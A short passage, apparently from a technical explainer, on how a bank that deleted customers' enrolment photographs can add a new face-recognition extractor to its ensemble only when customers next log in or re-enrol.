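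All this assumes that the bank still has the photographs. If it deleted them to protect customers' privacy, it can add the new member's embedding only when a customer next logs in or enrols again. Until then, it has to either keep the old member running as a fourth extractor or protect that customer with only two.
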